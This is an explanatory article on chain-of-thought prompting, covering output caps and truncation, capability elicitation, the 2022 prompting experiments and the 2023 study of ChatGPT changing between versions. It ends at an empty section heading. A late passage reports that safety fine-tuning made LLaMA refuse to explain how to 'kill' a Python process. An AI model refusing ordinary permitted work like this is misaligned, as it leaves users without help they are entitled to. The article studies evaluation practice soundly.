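# Chain-of-thought prompting of chat models: gains, longer outputs, truncation and measured capability

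## Step-by-step prompts, tokens and output limits

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained further to answer questions in conversation. On problems such as sums and logic puzzles, a chat model's answer is often more accurate when it writes out its working first. The response is also longer, so it takes more time, costs more, and can reach a length limit before the answer appears.

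An evaluator who gives an AI model the same exam twice, but changes the prompt or the output length limit, can get very different scores because of how these models produce text.

### Tokens and token-by-token generation

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. Spaces also affect how a text divides. For English prose, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule of four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens, but exact counts vary by model. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, often at different prices for input (the prompt) and output (the response).

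The model generates its response one token at a time. It takes in the prompt and computes how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one. That token joins the end of the text, and the model runs again on the whole of it to produce the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a function f that takes a text and returns a single token. If x is the prompt and the dot means joining one piece of text to another, then

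f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The text after k + 1 steps is the text after k steps plus one more token, and that token depends on everything before it.

Written steps can help because the model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. In a direct answer, it has to produce the first token of the answer from the question alone, but if it writes steps first, it can build on the results already in the text. Once it has written "17 × 20 = 340", for example, it can add to 340 without working out the product again. Mistakes also carry forward. If the next line gives 17 × 4 as 58, the total will probably come out as 398.

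There is also a mathematical argument about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chat models. Earlier theoretical work had shown, on standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve certain simple problems once they grow long enough, however well it is trained. One example is simulating a finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps is a problem of this kind.

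Merrill and Sabharwal found that how much intermediate tokens add depends on how many there are. If their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps (the input length raised to some fixed power), transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs apply to idealised transformers and show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in proofs of this sort, the generated tokens record the imitated machine's state and the contents of its memory.

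*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that written steps use up space and may be wrong, and that later computation may not use them. It suggests comparing a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own steps, correct steps supplied from outside, slightly corrupted steps, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text helped as much as real steps, the content of the steps could hardly explain the gain.

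### Direct answers, step-by-step prompts and reasoning models

In direct answering, the user asks for the answer alone and the model writes no steps. For example, the user might ask for 17 × 24 and add "Give only the number."

A user can prompt a model to work in steps by putting a few solved problems before the question, each with its working written out, so that the model continues the pattern. The user can also leave out the examples and add an instruction such as "think step by step". Researchers published the first experiments with both methods in 2022. Worked examples show the model a layout as well as a method, including where the final answer goes and in what form. An instruction alone leaves the layout to the model, which matters when a program has to find the answer.

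A reasoning model needs neither kind of prompt, because its developer has trained it to produce a long chain of thought unasked. The user often cannot see this reasoning. Some models offer both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and many products have a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that guides how much the model reasons. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens for one response, which the company bills as output.

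"Direct answer" can mean different things for different models. The prompt "Give only the number" keeps an ordinary chat model from writing out its working. A reasoning model given the same prompt may show only the number but still generate thousands of tokens to reach it. Researchers who compare answers "with steps" and "without steps" therefore have to state which type of model they used, and in which mode.

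### The output cap and how a response ends

Whoever runs a model can set an output cap, the largest number of tokens it may generate in one response. In many programming interfaces, the setting has a name like "max_tokens". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stresses that the cap is part of the test set-up, not a property of the model. A model can finish its response before reaching the cap.

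A response normally ends when the model generates a special marker that means the response is complete, or when the software halts generation at the cap. The second case is called truncation. The software doesn't shorten the working to fit, so the response can stop in the middle of a sum.

The programming interface usually reports why a response ended. According to Anthropic's guide *Stop reasons and fallback*, "end_turn" means that the model finished and "max_tokens" means that the output cap cut it off. A separate value covers a response that fills the context window, the total amount of text a model can handle at once, including the prompt. The interface treats all of these as successful responses, not errors, so an evaluation program that never checks the stop reason will grade a truncated response as if it were complete.

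Truncation can be harder to spot with reasoning models because the cap usually covers both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI warns that a response may reach its limit before any visible text appears, so the user pays for the prompt and the reasoning but gets no answer. It advises developers new to these models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Automatic marking normally scores truncated responses as wrong. The marking program has to find the final answer in the generated text before it can compare it with the key, which is called answer extraction. One common rule takes the number after a fixed marker such as "Answer:", and another takes the last number in the response. If the response breaks off before the answer, the program finds nothing or takes a number from the middle of the working. Verma notes that it then records a failure even when the reasoning up to that point was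 useful. Short output limits came from tests in which a single letter or label was a complete answer, so they are poorly suited to step-by-step responses.

### An example: 17 × 24 under a cap of thirty tokens

An invented case shows the parts working together. Take a model that multiplies correctly, and count every word, number, sign and punctuation mark as one token, which is simpler than what real systems do. To a direct prompt the model replies "Answer: 408", which is three tokens. To a step-by-step prompt it replies:

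> To multiply 17 by 24, we split 24 into 20 and 4. First 17 × 20 = 340. Then 17 × 4 = 68. The sum is 340 + 68 = 408. Answer: 408

That is forty tokens, about thirteen times as many. With a thirty-token cap, the response breaks off after "The sum" and scores zero, although every calculation up to that point is right.

| Response | Output cap | Text ends with | Rule: number after "Answer:" | Rule: last number in the text |
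|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | Answer: 408 | 408, right | 408, right |
| In steps | 30 | = 68. The sum | nothing found, wrong | 68, wrong |
| In steps | 37 | 340 + 68 = 408. | nothing found, wrong | 408, right |
| In steps | 50 | Answer: 408 | 408, right | 408, right |

At a cap of 37 tokens, one extraction rule marks the same text wrong and the other marks it right. Neither rule is always reliable. The marker rule misses correct answers that the model formats differently, while the last-number rule can pick up a number from the working or from a remark after the answer.

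Over a whole test, the effect depends on the truncation rate, the share of responses that reach the cap. If every truncated response counts as wrong, then

score = (1 − truncation rate) × accuracy among finished responses

A model might get 70 per cent of a set of sums right when it answers directly. With written steps, it gets 95 per cent of the finished ones right, but the output cap truncates 40 per cent of its responses, so its score is 0.6 × 95, or 57 per cent. An evaluator who looks only at the two totals will conclude that written steps made the model worse. Raising the cap until almost no responses reach it would reverse the result, though the new score might fall a little short of 95 per cent, since the sums that need the longest working are often the hardest. When a low score comes with a high truncation rate, Verma advises raising the cap and measuring again before drawing any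 conclusion about the model. Verma's measurements on a mathematics benchmark show that the cap alone can move a score across almost the whole scale.

### Elicitation and measured capability

In elicitation, an evaluator tries to bring out what a model can do through the choice of prompt, settings, tools and budget. A step-by-step prompt is one of the simplest techniques. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, includes others, such as giving the model a Python interpreter or generating several responses and keeping the best. The institute cites research in which elicitation techniques in general, not just step-by-step prompting, improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

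Elicitation can understate or overstate a model's abilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that default settings may hide a model's abilities. It also warns against adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, which fits the prompt to those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest unseen for the final run.

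According to the guide, evaluators comparing models should always mark the outputs by the same rules, but how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If every model gets the same prompt and it suits one of them badly, the result is poor evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt. Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids this problem, but the comparison then partly reflects how hard someone worked on each prompt. Either approach can be justified, provided the evaluator states which one produced the numbers.

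For these reasons, a score describes a model together with its prompt, settings, output cap and answer extraction. Measured capability is the score under one stated set of these choices, so the same model has a separate measured capability for each set. In the example, the step-by-step prompt scores zero at a cap of thirty, which is useful to know if a product cuts responses there, but it is false that the model cannot multiply 17 by 24. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly classes a run that stopped early because of a wrong token limit as a "spurious" failure, meaning one unrelated to the model's underlying ability. The international guide therefore recommends that evaluators keep the model version, prompt templates, settings and scoring rules with the full record of outputs.

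A company that chooses between models using scores from truncated outputs may reject the one that would have served it best. A safety tester who relies on such scores may pass a dangerous model as harmless. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers therefore requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise such underestimates, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

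## The 2022 experiments that introduced step-by-step prompts

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a language model to write out its working usually trained it on a collection of worked solutions. In January 2022, a team at Google showed that a prompt alone could make a model do this. In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems before each arithmetic question and let the model continue the pattern. In May, another group replaced the examples with a single sentence.

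### Eight worked examples

It was already common to put solved problems in a prompt, but the examples usually gave only a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues added the working. In their paper's example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard prompt follows the question with just the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. Both prompts contain the same questions and answers, so any difference in score comes from the working.

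With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes out steps for the new question too. One test question was how many pounds of insects a flock of ten ducks needs per day if each duck needs 3.5 pounds per week. Google's LaMDA model first calculated that the flock needs 35 pounds per week, then divided by seven and answered 5.

The tennis ball problem illustrated the method, but for the experiments the team wrote eight similar examples by hand, on subjects such as trees, parked cars and chocolates, and used them in nearly all its arithmetic tests. It tested Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, which ranged from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. The January version of the paper covered only LaMDA, and later versions added the other models.

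The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school-level word problems, most of which take several steps. The largest PaLM model solved 17.9 per cent of them when it answered directly and 56.9 per cent when it wrote out the steps first. The previous best, 55 per cent, came from a GPT-3 model that researchers had trained for the task and paired with a second model to check its solutions.

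| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, direct (%) | GSM8K, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues found that small models gained little from written steps or did worse with them. Most models with fewer than ten billion parameters scored lower, and their working was fluent but illogical. Some failures came from answer extraction, because small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer that a program could read. Size was not the only factor, since with written steps the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored twice as high as a LaMDA model more than double its size. Even the largest models gained little on sums that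 took only one or two steps.

The team also examined some of LaMDA's written reasoning. Of 50 responses with the right answer, 49 reached it by sound reasoning. In the exception, a third of 36 penguins went swimming and another third went to eat. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and stopped there, but the answer was still right because 12 penguins were also left over. Among 50 wrong responses, 46 per cent needed only a small fix, such as correcting a calculation or adding one missing step. Most of the others were based on a misreading of the question. Using a calculator program to redo the arithmetic in the written steps raised the largest PaLM model's score only from 56.9 to 58.6 per cent, so arithmetic mistakes explain few of its remaining errors.

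### Which part of the written steps helps

Wei and colleagues then ran three ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see whether the effect remains. They used LaMDA with 137 billion parameters because they could run GPT-3 and PaLM only a limited number of times. The table gives LaMDA's scores on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems.

| What the examples in the prompt contain | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
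|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |

**Equation only.** To test whether steps help only because they produce the equation to be solved, the team had the model write the equation without the sentences around it. This gave about half of the full gain on the easier problems and none on GSM8K. In one problem, a table tennis player scores 4 points in the first twenty minutes and 25 per cent more in the next twenty. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which uses a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points and also gets the arithmetic wrong. With full steps, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in all. Turning a story into an equation itself takes several steps, and the sentences seem to help with that.

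Extra tokens might also help regardless of their content, because the model does some computation for each one. To test this, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before its answer, and it scored almost the same as when it answered directly. They concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The test is weaker than it looks, because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation, and a full worked solution is usually much longer.

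**Steps after the answer.** Worked examples might also help by activating relevant knowledge from training, in which case the model would not need its own steps. To test this, the team placed the steps after the answer in the examples, so the model still saw worked examples but had to answer before writing any steps of its own. The gain disappeared again.

The January version of the paper shows the same pattern more sharply on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic problems. LaMDA scored 45.0 per cent when it wrote steps before the answer, 7.6 per cent when it answered directly, and between 5.7 and 7.7 per cent in the three ablations. For this model at least, the steps improved accuracy only when they had content and came before the answer.

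The wording of the examples also affected scores, though less. When different members of the team wrote the working for the same eight problems, LaMDA's GSM8K score varied between 14.3 and 17.6 per cent, and a deliberately terse style lowered it to 11.1. All of these scores were higher than those from direct answering. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone, one person's examples gave 99.6 per cent and another's 71.4. The team also tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two members failed to write a prompt that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with a third member's prompt. If only the first two had tried, they could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do it. Wei and colleagues describe scores from standard prompts as a lower bound on what a model can do.

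### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples take effort to write and must suit the task. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues replaced them with the sentence "Let's think step by step." Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

An instruction alone does not fix where the answer will appear, so Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice:

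1. The first prompt contains the question, followed by "Let's think step by step" as the opening words of the answer. The model continues from there and writes its working.
2. The second prompt contains all of that text, including the working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence.

The program then takes the first number in the completion, so it records "probably 375 and 376" as 375. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the first capital letter. In the direct condition, the prompt puts "The answer (arabic numerals) is" immediately after the question, which leaves the model no room to work through the problem.

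| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples without working | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding the sentence raised the model's accuracy far more than giving it eight examples without working, but less than giving it eight examples with working. PaLM with 540 billion parameters improved by similar amounts when given the sentence, from 25.5 to 66.1 per cent on MultiArith and from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K. As in the earlier experiments, small models did not benefit.

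Kojima and colleagues also compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5 per cent, "Let's think" scored 57.5, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5, slightly below the score with no phrase at all. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described a program that searched for better phrases. The best one it found, a longer sentence asking the model to work step by step to be sure of the answer, raised the same model's scores to 82.0 per cent on MultiArith and 43.0 on GSM8K. These results suggest that the phrase has to encourage reasoning, and that even among phrases that do, the exact wording can change the score by twenty points or more.

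The phrase used to extract the answer can matter just as much. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge and some inference, the model scored 12.7 per cent when it answered directly and 54.8 per cent with steps if the extraction phrase was "The answer (Yes or No) is". With the plainer "The answer is", it scored 54.3 per cent directly and 52.3 per cent with steps. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the score of 12.7 per cent probably means that the program often found no usable "yes" or "no". On MultiArith, the same change of phrase raised the direct score only from 17.7 to 22.7 per cent, and the gain from steps remained large.

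The output cap was 128 tokens for most models and 256 for PaLM, which is low by today's standards. Because the second prompt asked for the answer separately, the model could still give one even if the cap had cut off its working. The model also sometimes reached the right answer, continued with unnecessary steps, and changed the answer to a wrong one.

### Why written steps allow more computation

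The main explanation for these gains is that the number of layers in a transformer limits how many dependent calculations it can do, one after another, before it produces a token. The model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer combines information from the tokens so far and passes its results to the next. A single layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

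Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit. Once the model has written a result, it takes that result as input and can use all its layers again to build on it. More tokens therefore allow more serial computation, in which each calculation depends on earlier ones.

Some tasks seem to need step-by-step reasoning. To find out whether two stations on a large railway map are connected, a person follows the lines from stop to stop, and each move depends on the one before. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives theoretical evidence that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer this kind of question directly once the map is large enough.

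Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made the argument exact. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT. If n is the length of the input and T(n) is any polynomial, their main theorem is

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The right side is the set that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve if it writes about T(n) tokens before its answer. By the theorem, every problem in the first set is also in the second.

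In the proof, the transformer writes one token per gate. For example, if the circuit computes "B and not A", with A = 0 and B = 1, the transformer first looks up A, applies NOT and writes 1. It then looks up B and that 1, applies AND and writes the answer, 1. A circuit with a thousand gates in a row would take a thousand tokens, but no extra layers.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The number of layers and the numerical precision stay fixed as the input grows. (The 1 in the formula stands for constant precision.)
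- The embedding size, which is how many numbers represent each token, grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that every position can have its own label.
- The transformer may have different weights for each input length. If a single procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, the result for polynomially many steps matches Merrill and Sabharwal's.

Like Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs, the theorem doesn't show whether training would find suitable weights. It also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas real models have a fixed maximum context, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* points out.

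Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with constant precision that answers directly cannot tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If the precision can grow with the input, their argument that steps make a difference relies on a standard conjecture about the limits of parallel computation.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch. One task was to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing. With steps, they could learn the task. Training on worked steps also gives a model more information about the task, so the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate results without writing them down before answering. On this task and two others that probably need serial computation,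 the models that wrote their steps did best, and their advantage was largest when they had few layers.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) similarly reports that written steps helped existing language models on problems that need serial computation but not on problems that a model can solve in parallel. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 per cent of GSM8K with steps and 5.2 per cent after being trained to answer without them.

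The serial account also fits the dots ablation. A dot records no result, so the next token has nothing new to build on. Dots may still let a model do more calculations in parallel. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to use dots on a search problem that it could split into independent parts. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, while the version without dots failed. Commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests, but some recent large models do benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that meaningless filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent. The 2022 finding that dots are useless therefore applies to LaMDA and its contemporaries but not to language models in general.

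### Applying the 2022 numbers to current models

Wei, Kojima and their colleagues tested models trained to predict text and, in some cases, to follow instructions. None had a trained reasoning stage. Kojima and colleagues point out that OpenAI's description of its training data shows no special preparation for multi-step problems. When such a model answered directly, it wrote nothing between the question and the answer.

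A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt includes "Let's think step by step". Comparing runs with and without the phrase therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions under which PaLM's score rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. That rise doesn't predict how much the phrase will add today. The finding that steps help only very large models may not apply today either, because it describes models trained by the methods of the time.

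The closest modern equivalent is to compare one model's thinking and non-thinking modes, provided that the non-thinking mode answers immediately. To get immediate answers from Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, Brauer and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block before the answer, so that the model would continue as if its reasoning had already ended.

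## The same prompt on ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Wei, Kojima and their colleagues changed the prompt and kept the model the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, instead sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They found that the instruction to think step by step greatly improved the March version of GPT-4's answers but did almost nothing for the June version's.

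Both are hosted models, which OpenAI runs on its own computers and people use through a website or a programming interface. OpenAI can update a hosted model without changing its name, but it also kept dated copies, called snapshots, for developers. Chen and colleagues compared the snapshots from March and June 2023.

The researchers later changed some of the test questions, so the July and October versions of their paper give different results for what looks like the same test.

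### Five hundred prime numbers

In the July version, the mathematics test had 500 questions. Each asked whether a given number was prime and then gave the instruction "Think step by step and then answer '[Yes]' or '[No]'." The square brackets make the answer easy for a marking program to find.

| Model | Accuracy in March (%) | Accuracy in June (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 821.2 characters in March, 3.8 in June |
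| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 86.8 | About 40 per cent longer in June |

One of the numbers was 17077. A person can test by hand whether it is prime by dividing it by each of the 31 primes up to its square root, about 130.7, since any larger factor would be paired with a smaller one. The March version of GPT-4 set out this method in four steps: check whether the number is even, find the square root, list the primes below it, and see whether any of them divides 17077. It correctly concluded that the number is prime. The June version answered "No" without writing any steps.

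The response lengths show that this was typical. "[No]" is four characters long, so an average of 3.8 characters means almost every June response was a bare answer. By OpenAI's rough rule of four characters per token, GPT-4's output fell from about 200 tokens per question to one. The June responses were therefore much cheaper, but a researcher would have been wrong to report them as results "with chain of thought", because the model answered directly even though the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

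GPT-3.5 had a different problem in March, when it tended to write "[No]" before its reasoning. For 17077, the reasoning was sound and concluded that the number is prime, but the response was marked on the "[No]" at the start. Steps written after the answer could not influence it, and they had not helped LaMDA in Wei and colleagues' test either. By June, GPT-3.5 wrote its steps first and then answered "[Yes]". Part of its improvement may therefore come from the change in order. A rule that took the model's last statement as its answer would have marked the March response to 17077 as correct.

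### Accuracy or a habit of guessing

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100 per cent and one that always answered "No" would score zero. Many readers took the fall from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent as proof that GPT-4 had become worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test using only primes could not show this.

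The numbers came from an earlier paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer will then invent a justification for it. The paper used 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 because a model that wrongly says "No" may make up factors to support its answer. The correct answer is "Yes" for every number, which suits that test but makes the set a poor measure of accuracy.

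Narayanan and Kapoor ran the same test on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes and lay in the same range as the original numbers. They left out any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were equally bad, and that the updates had only changed which answer each model favoured.

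They also doubted that the March version's reasoning was real. Asked about 19997, GPT-4 listed the primes to check, then stated that none of them divides the number, without doing any of the divisions. Such text looks like a chain of thought but contains no intermediate results for the model to build on.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that a model gains most of its capabilities in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper, is repeated regularly, and can bring out or suppress capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's capabilities to stay much the same between updates, while its behaviour could vary a great deal. This is a general argument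 about how companies trained models in 2023, not a measurement of GPT-4. It fits reasoning models less well, because their training after pretraining is meant to make them better at solving problems.

### The revised test

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 50 per cent. Zou presented the results in a talk later in 2023, which Fiddler AI published as *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 scored about 84 per cent in March and about 50 per cent in June. The instruction raised its score by about 24 percentage points in March and by essentially nothing in June.

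A model that answered "No" every time would get the June score, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said. Their account fits the March score less well. If the March version still recognised about 98 per cent of the primes, it must have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, and a model that always guesses "prime" would get none.

The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had picked from the hardest ones, the roughly one in twenty between 1,000 and 20,000 that have no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues included easier numbers, such as 4323, which is divisible by 3. The March version may have found many small factors and called a number prime whenever it found none, but it did not find them reliably. For 4323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is 4323, and concluded that the number was prime.

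The October version of the paper also includes a second response to the question about 19997, in which the March version of GPT-4 wrote out a quotient for every prime up to 139. A few of the quotients are slightly wrong, but the response comes close to giving a remainder for each possible factor, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said would be clear evidence of reasoning. Apparently, the same model with the same prompt could do the divisions in one run and skip them in another.

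Another test in the October version is less open to the objection about guessing. Chen and colleagues asked the models how many "happy" numbers there are in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. Each step depends on the previous result, so writing out the steps should help.

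| Model and version | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0 | 83.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2 | 30.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6 | 48.2 | 20.6 |

Without the chain-of-thought instruction, GPT-4 did slightly better in June than in March, but it lost almost all of the gain from adding the instruction. In June it usually answered that the range contained one happy number, whatever the range was. GPT-3.5 changed in the other direction, as it had on the primes. It sometimes ran over the token limit on this task, which may have lowered its scores.

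The first headline result, the fall from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's mathematical ability. The evidence is much stronger that GPT-4 changed how it responds to the instruction to think step by step. The change appears in the response lengths and in both tests in the revised paper, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced it when they gave the June version that instruction and it answered only yes or no.

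It is less certain whether the June version could still have solved the problems. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. However, in their July reply they did not report a prompt that restored the March scores. They also accepted that the distinction between lost capability and changed behaviour is little comfort to someone whose prompt has stopped working.

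### Formatting changes that looked like lost ability

The programming test in the same study shows more clearly how a change in behaviour can be mistaken for a change in capability. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, asked for "the code only", and submitted each response directly to the site's automatic judge. In the July version of the paper, the share of GPT-4's responses that passed fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June.

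The June version had started adding formatting marks before and after its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. The judge could not run a program with those marks in it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. For the October version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested the code again. The March version of GPT-4 now scored 52 per cent and the June version 70 per cent, so the June version was better at solving these problems, though worse at following the formatting instruction.

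In another test, it was the March version that used the wrong format. The researchers connected GPT-4 to a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. With this setup, GPT-4 got 1.2 per cent of the questions right in March and 37.8 per cent in June. In one March case, the model found the correct answer but did not format its response as the program required, so the program returned an error.

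Scores for following instructions can mislead in the same way. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, they marked 99.5 per cent of its responses correct in March and 0.5 per cent in June. The June version used the brackets but wrote the answer with a capital letter. A marking program that ignored capitals would probably have found little change.

Random variation in a model's answers to the same question explains little of the change between versions. On a set of opinion survey questions, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8 per cent of answers for March and 7.0 per cent for June.

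### Why the response to the instruction changed

OpenAI did not publish what it had changed, so outsiders could only guess at the cause. Zou suspected a side effect of fine-tuning, possibly of training meant to make the model safer. GPT-4 had become more cautious over the same period, answering 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June. To test whether safety training could have such side effects, his team fine-tuned open models, including Meta's LLaMA, to refuse dangerous requests. LLaMA then also refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. This shows that safety training can have side effects, but not that it caused the changes in GPT-4.

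Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The software developer Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem, because developers cannot build dependable software on a platform that changes every few months without documentation.

### Checking a hosted model for changes

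A prompt that works on a hosted model can stop working even if the user changes nothing. A dated snapshot of the model gives some protection, but in 2023 OpenAI kept each one for only a few months and then required developers to move to a newer version. Changes to a product's default settings can have the same effect, as they did with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in 2026.

Such changes are still common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers in 2025 monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They repeatedly requested a single token and recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate, which is a cheap way to detect changes. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked two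 of the providers about the changes. Both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

Even a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" may not refer to a fixed configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses configuration changes behind such names when the provider still regards the model as the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes detecting changes from outside by sending the same set of prompts at intervals and comparing the responses statistically.

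Simpler checks would have caught the 2023 changes in responses to step-by-step prompts. An evaluator could have seen the response length fall from 821 characters to 4 without knowing the correct answers. An evaluator can also count how many responses contain written steps, check whether the steps come before the answer, and rerun the questions without the step-by-step instruction to see how much it still helps. Checking the length and the steps is harder with reasoning models because their chain of thought is often hidden.

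## Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU, and later comparisons under unequal settings

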